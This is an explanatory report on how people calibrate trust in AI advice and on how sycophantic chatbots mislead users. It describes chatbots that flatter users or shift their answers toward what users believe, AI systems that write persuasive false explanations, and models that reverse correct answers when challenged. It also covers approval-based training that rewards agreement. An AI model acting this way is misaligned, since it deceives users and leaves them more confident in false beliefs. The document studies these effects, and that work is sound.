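*b* is a person's general trust in the AI, and *w* is how strongly they respond to its confidence. People started with *b* at about 0.60 and *w* at about 0.69, so they took a stated confidence of 80% to mean an 83% chance that the AI was right. To correct for an overconfident AI, people mainly need to lower *b*, but if its confidence is reversed, so that higher confidence means a lower chance of being right, they need a negative *w*.

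After each trial, *w* changes by the product of a learning rate, the size of the surprise and the log-odds of the stated confidence. When the AI was wrong, the learning rate was 0.50 for people who mastered the reversal and 0.015 for those who didn't. One wrong answer given with 80% confidence would therefore lower *w* from 0.69 to about 0.12 in the first group, but only to 0.67 in the second.

These participants had no information of their own about the dots, so they only had to give up a belief about what confidence means. The counsellor in the invented example has a harder task, because they would have to learn that their own worry is misleading.

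In *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) calculated how alignment affects how hard it is to learn to use AI advice. In the card game, with four levels of human confidence and 13 of AI confidence, a player who assumes nothing has to learn the best decision for each of 52 combinations. With perfect alignment, they have to learn only four thresholds, one for each level of their own confidence, such as "when I am fairly unsure, guess red if the AI gives more than 45%".

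A learner's *regret* is how much more it loses in total than someone who knew the best rule from the start. Over *T* decisions, with *H* levels of human confidence and *B* of AI confidence, regret in the worst case grows at least in proportion to √(*H* × *B* × *T*). Under perfect alignment, a learner can keep it to the order of √(*H* × *T* × log *T*), however many levels the AI uses. Corvelo Benz and colleagues ran learning programs on data from the card game and from an older study with four tasks. Programs that assumed alignment learned faster in every case except a task about people's incomes, where the outcome did not rise steadily with the AI's confidence. The test shows what can be learned from the data, but no people took part, so it does not show how well people would learn.

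### Work where outcomes take months

The kitchen and dot experiments suggest that people can come to accept advice they first found absurd, but many don't, even with quick, accurate feedback. We should expect people to learn more slowly at work. Li and Steyvers expect delayed or missing feedback to make their task harder, but they did not test this, and none of the experiments above delayed the outcomes.

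Chance adds to the delay. In the earlier made-up example, the risk of long unemployment was 50% for registered graduates and 40% for other registered people. To tell this difference from luck, a counsellor would need outcomes for about 200 people in each group, because only then is the difference of 10 points twice its standard error of 5. That could take years of casework, and few people could keep such a tally in their heads. An employment service could find the pattern much sooner by pooling the records of all its counsellors. Showing counsellors old cases with known outcomes, as Wan and colleagues recommended, would also bring the feedback closer to the speed of a game.

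Old cases are less useful when the outcome is seen only after certain decisions, which is called the selective labels problem. Players see the card whatever they guess, and Corvelo Benz and colleagues assume in their theory that outcomes are always seen. But they point out that a lender learns whether someone repays only after granting the loan. A loan officer who distrusts one feature and always refuses applicants because of it will never see evidence that the distrust is mistaken. Random tests like Zalando's could supply that evidence, but a hospital could rarely justify running them on patients.

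## People who ask a chatbot about something they already believe

The players in the kitchen and card games could learn from results because the results did not depend on what they believed. Most of the advice in the earlier cases did not depend on the user's beliefs either. QCancer, for example, gives the same risk for a patient whatever the GP expects. But a chatbot built on a *language model*, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce plausible writing, gives its reasons in prose and can pick up the user's belief from the question and shift its answer towards it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether films are getting longer, "or is it just me?" The user will probably get an affirming answer, and so will someone who asks whether films are getting shorter.

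### Advice scripted to agree or disagree

In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) tested how people react when spoken AI advice confirms or contradicts their own diagnosis. In their online experiment, 81 people each read eight short descriptions of symptoms. For each description, they chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then heard a recommendation with a short reason and decided again. The researchers had written all the recommendations in advance, and the software played one that matched the participant's choice in four cases and one that contradicted it in the other four. Half the recommendations came in a human-like voice with audible breaths and hesitations, and half in a flat machine voice.

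| | AI agreed | AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Changed diagnosis | 1.2% | 45.7% |
| Confidence before | 4.46 | 4.42 |
| Confidence after | 5.42 | 4.34 |
| Average time for final decision | 2.7 seconds | 6.0 seconds |

The voice made no detectable difference to any of these results. Participants rated the human-like voice as more trustworthy but no more competent. They were not asked how much they trusted the recommendations.

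Confidence ratings rose by about a point when the AI agreed with people and hardly fell when it disagreed, which Röthlingshöfer and colleagues interpret as confirmation bias. An unbiased person could show the same pattern, because someone who switches diagnoses then rates their confidence in the new one. Suppose a person gives their own diagnosis a 60% chance and the other two 20% each, and the AI is right 70% of the time, with its errors split equally between the wrong options. By Bayes' rule, the person's confidence rises to 88% if the AI agrees. If the AI recommends another diagnosis, that one rises to 54% and the original falls to 35%, so the person switches and reports 54%, only six points less than before.

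The researchers also found that confidence fell by only 0.36 points among people who kept their diagnosis after a disagreement. This is better evidence of bias. But these people may have trusted the AI less to begin with, in which case they had less reason to lose confidence.

The software would have agreed with any diagnosis the participant chose, so its agreement was not evidence that the diagnosis was right. Participants did not know this and became a point more confident. The analysis did not treat any diagnosis as the correct one, so it cannot show how often this confidence was misplaced. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which AI advice that repeated a pathologist's wrong estimate reinforced the error.

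### How many people read the reasons

Agreement also makes people less likely to examine an explanation. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, 283 participants predicted whether university students would drop out, saw an AI suggestion and decided again. Some participants saw the AI's explanation in prose, although the AI was not a language model. Others saw the same information as a bar chart or highlighting, and the rest saw no explanation.

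The researchers hid an instruction in the explanation for one case, telling people to choose the wrong answer. Of the participants who saw this case, 87% did not follow the instruction. Some may have read it and ignored it, but most had probably not read the explanation closely. They had little reason to, because the AI had agreed with every participant's first answer in this case. Across all cases, people took about half as long to make their final decision when the AI agreed with them.

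When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 43% of the time. Prose was most persuasive to people without experience of AI, but it did not help them recognise mistakes. They switched 77% of the time when the AI was right and they were wrong, and 73% of the time when the AI was wrong and they were right. For people with experience of AI, the figures were 51% and 37%. These patterns come from a later exploratory analysis of a study planned for other questions, so the exact figures need confirmation.

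### False answers with convincing reasons

A language model can also write reasons for a false answer. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, tested the effect of such reasons on 1,192 people. Each participant rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI's verdict, and could then revise the rating. About half the verdicts were deceptive. Some participants saw only "true" or "false", while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model.

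A deceptive verdict without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation increased these effects by another 0.32 and 0.72 points, respectively. Deceptive explanations changed ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones.

Danry and colleagues had not preregistered the comparison between deceptive and honest explanations, and its result may partly reflect people's initial ratings. Someone who first rates a true headline at 4 can raise that rating by only one point after an honest explanation but can lower it by three after a deceptive one. The comparison between verdicts with and without reasons avoids this problem, so it is stronger evidence that the reasons themselves persuaded people.

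The researchers also checked whether each explanation was logically valid, meaning that its reasons, if true, would prove its conclusion about the headline. One deceptive explanation supported a false headline about an "Abort-a-Palooza" event by saying that Planned Parenthood, an American health organisation, had announced a bus tour for an abortion campaign. Even if the tour was real, that would not show that the event was real. Participants believed false headlines less when the deceptive explanation was invalid than when it was valid. For true headlines, validity made no clear difference.

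Checking the logic is therefore only a partial defence, because a valid argument can still rest on invented facts. The earlier law-school questions contained everything people needed to check the model's argument, but a headline does not contain the facts needed to check an explanation of it. When the explanations were deceptive, people who called themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic believed false headlines slightly more than others did.

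Conversation gives a chatbot more chances to persuade. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) bases the claim in its title on four studies in which a chatbot argued for or against a conspiracy theory. Each participant named a theory they were unsure about, so the studies did not test whether a chatbot can overcome a firm belief.

### How chatbots come to agree

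*Sycophancy* is a language model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or independent judgement. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) defines it as a change in the model's answer caused by the user stating a belief, since a model may also agree because the user is right. Researchers can detect this change by asking the same question with and without the belief.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured how much GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, favors answers that users already believe. On questions with two possible answers, where 50% would be neutral, the default model chose the one that matched the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time. In another test, after a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer, the default model's accuracy was 60%, compared with 82% when its instructions put accuracy before agreement. The two versions did about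 equally well on questions without such pressure, so a difference in knowledge did not explain the gap.

*SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) cites experiments in which models were more sycophantic when users made a statement than when they asked a question, and even more so when users wrote in the first person. Part of this effect may have little to do with pleasing the user. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) proposes to test this by attributing the same false claim either to the user or to another source. If the model shifts towards the claim in both cases, some of the apparent deference is a general response to claims in the text.

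Training on human approval is a likely cause of the rest. After a language model learns from text, developers commonly ask people which of two answers they prefer, then adjust the model to produce answers that people would rate highly. Suppose raters compare an answer that supports a user's false belief with one that corrects it. In 20% of comparisons, they check the facts and choose the correction. In the other 80%, they go by impression and choose the agreeable answer 70% of the time. The agreeable answer wins 56% of all comparisons, so training makes such answers more common, even though no rater knowingly preferred a falsehood.

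In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had become too sycophantic. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy. The effect of training therefore depends on which kinds of approval it rewards. Batista and Griffiths add that a model may interpret a request for help with an idea as a request to support the idea.

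### More certain and no closer to the truth

Batista and Griffiths showed that an agreeable chatbot can mislead even a person who reasons without bias. Their 557 participants tried to discover a rule for sequences of three numbers, starting from the example 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even. In each of three rounds, participants told a chatbot their guess and how sure they were, and the chatbot gave them another sequence.

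Suppose a participant thinks the rule is equally likely to be "even numbers rising by two" or "any even numbers", and mentions the first idea to the chatbot. The chatbot replies with 8-10-12. If only 1 in 20 random sequences of even numbers rise by two, a participant who thinks this example was chosen at random should become 95% sure of the first rule (1 / (1 + 0.05)). A second such example would raise this to 99.8%. But the chatbot picked the examples because the participant had mentioned that rule, and would have picked them whichever rule was true, so they are not evidence for either rule and the participant should have stayed at 50%.

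The researchers gave the chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, different instructions for different participants:

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instruction (default) | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| From a random list | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The default chatbot had about the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. Random sequences helped most. Participants who saw them also became much less confident, which was mostly justified because 70% of them still had the wrong rule.

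A participant who thinks the numbers must rise by two is wrong that a feature, the spacing, matters. A sequence such as 2-8-14 would show that this belief conflicts with the rule, but the participant never sees the conflict if the chatbot offers only sequences like 8-10-12.

Selective facts seem to have a similar effect in politics. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments with 3,285 people, in which short conversations with sycophantic chatbots made political opinions more extreme and more certain. The one-sided choice of facts caused this effect, while validation made the conversations more enjoyable. A chatbot that stopped flattering its users could therefore still make them overconfident. Participants also saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased.

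### Trust in a chatbot that agrees

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified. After eight rounds, people whose chatbot took their side rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the chatbot 8–9% more and were more inclined to use it again.

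The other chatbot opposed its users, so this experiment cannot show how either chatbot compares with a neutral adviser. It also cannot show whether any particular user was wrong, since only the user described the conflict. In a second experiment, with 804 people, Cheng and colleagues used real posts from an online community that had judged each writer to be in the wrong. People who imagined themselves as the writer reacted in the same way to an AI response that took their side.

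Naveed and Fain asked 200 people to discuss three policy questions with chatbots, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. They compared a default chatbot with ones told to put accuracy first or to be more sycophantic. Average trust was 4.26 out of 5 for the default chatbot and 3.73 for the one told to put accuracy first. Instructions to be more sycophantic did not raise trust above the default, perhaps because the default chatbot already agreed with people so often.

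Participants changed their opinion in about 37% of discussions, with no clear difference between chatbots. But their confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first chatbot, compared with 3.6% of those with the default one. The accuracy-first instructions may also have changed the chatbot's tone, so people may have disliked that rather than its disagreement. A developer who chose between the two by user ratings would still pick the default chatbot, which gave up more correct answers under pressure.

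### When the adviser gives way

A Portuguese job counsellor could override the model's rating of a graduate, but the counsellor's opinion did not change the model's prediction. A chatbot can end the conflict by changing its answer to match the user's belief, and the user may then mistake its agreement for an independent second opinion.

The earlier example of the coach shows how this makes agreement less reliable. When the coach and the system judge independently, they agree in 62 of 100 cases and are right in 56 of those, or 90%. Now suppose the coach states a view first, and the system adopts it in half of the 38 cases where they would have disagreed. They then seem to agree in 81 cases but are right in only 63 of them, or 78%. If the system always adopts the coach's view, they agree every time and are right 70% of the time, the same as the coach alone.

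If the system changes its answer to match the coach's view, the usual measures of reliance would miss the conflict between them. The agreement fraction would rise to 100%, which looks like complete reliance on the system. Weight on advice would be undefined, because the system's advice would no longer differ from the coach's initial view. To find the conflict, a researcher would have to ask the system the same question without including the coach's view.

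Users can do this too, by asking a neutral question before they reveal what they think. Challenging the answer afterwards is a poor way to test it. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites evidence that adding "Are you sure?" can make models reverse correct answers. A human expert who backs down when challenged has often noticed a mistake, but a chatbot may back down even when it was right.

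### Beliefs about causes

Most of these experiments tested beliefs about an answer, an event or a political question, rather than about how one thing affects another:

| Experiment | What the belief was about |
|---|---|
| Röthlingshöfer and colleagues | A diagnosis |
| *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* | A prediction about a student |
| Danry and colleagues | Whether a headline or trivia statement is true |
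| Batista and Griffiths | A rule for number sequences |
| *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* | Political opinions |
| Cheng and colleagues | Who was in the right in a personal conflict |
| Naveed and Fain | Policy opinions |
| Bo and colleagues | Causes of a program's poor results |

A diagnosis names a cause of the symptoms, but Röthlingshöfer and colleagues did not ask participants how much each symptom should count, so their experiment measured output conflicts.

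The experiment by Bo and colleagues comes closest to a feature conflict. They asked 24 students to improve two small machine-learning programs, each with four planted errors, and measured, before and after, what the students believed was wrong. Each student used a sycophantic chatbot for one program and a more corrective one for the other. Students closed an average of 49% of the performance gap between the faulty program and a fully repaired one with the corrective chatbot, and 5% with the sycophantic one.

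The students asked the two chatbots similar questions, and about the same number contained a misconception. The corrective chatbot weakened the students' false beliefs, while the sycophantic one had no clear effect on them. One student received irrelevant code that confirmed their belief, took it as a sign of being on the right track, and spent several exchanges trying to make it run. Another rejected the corrective chatbot's accurate warning about a problem in the program and still believed afterwards that the program did not have that problem.

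Students rated the two chatbots as equally helpful and reliable, and 17 of the 24 noticed no difference in how much the chatbots agreed with them. Several blamed their own questions for the sycophantic chatbot's poor advice. A second language model that knew the planted errors told both chatbots which of the student's beliefs were wrong. An ordinary chatbot doesn't have this help, so making it less agreeable would probably achieve less than it did in the experiment.

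Chatbots can also encourage false causal beliefs when the user gives no sign of what they think. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) gave four recent models the same statistical relationships in academic questions and in requests for practical advice. The models distinguished association from cause in at least 92% of their academic answers, but in only 7% to 18% of their practical ones. A manager at an employment service who asks how to help unemployed graduates may therefore get advice that assumes their degrees are the reason they are struggling to find work. When the researchers asked the models to reconsider in terms of causal relationships, at least 71% of the answers made the distinction again. But a user is unlikely to ask for this unless they already suspect that the association might not be causal.
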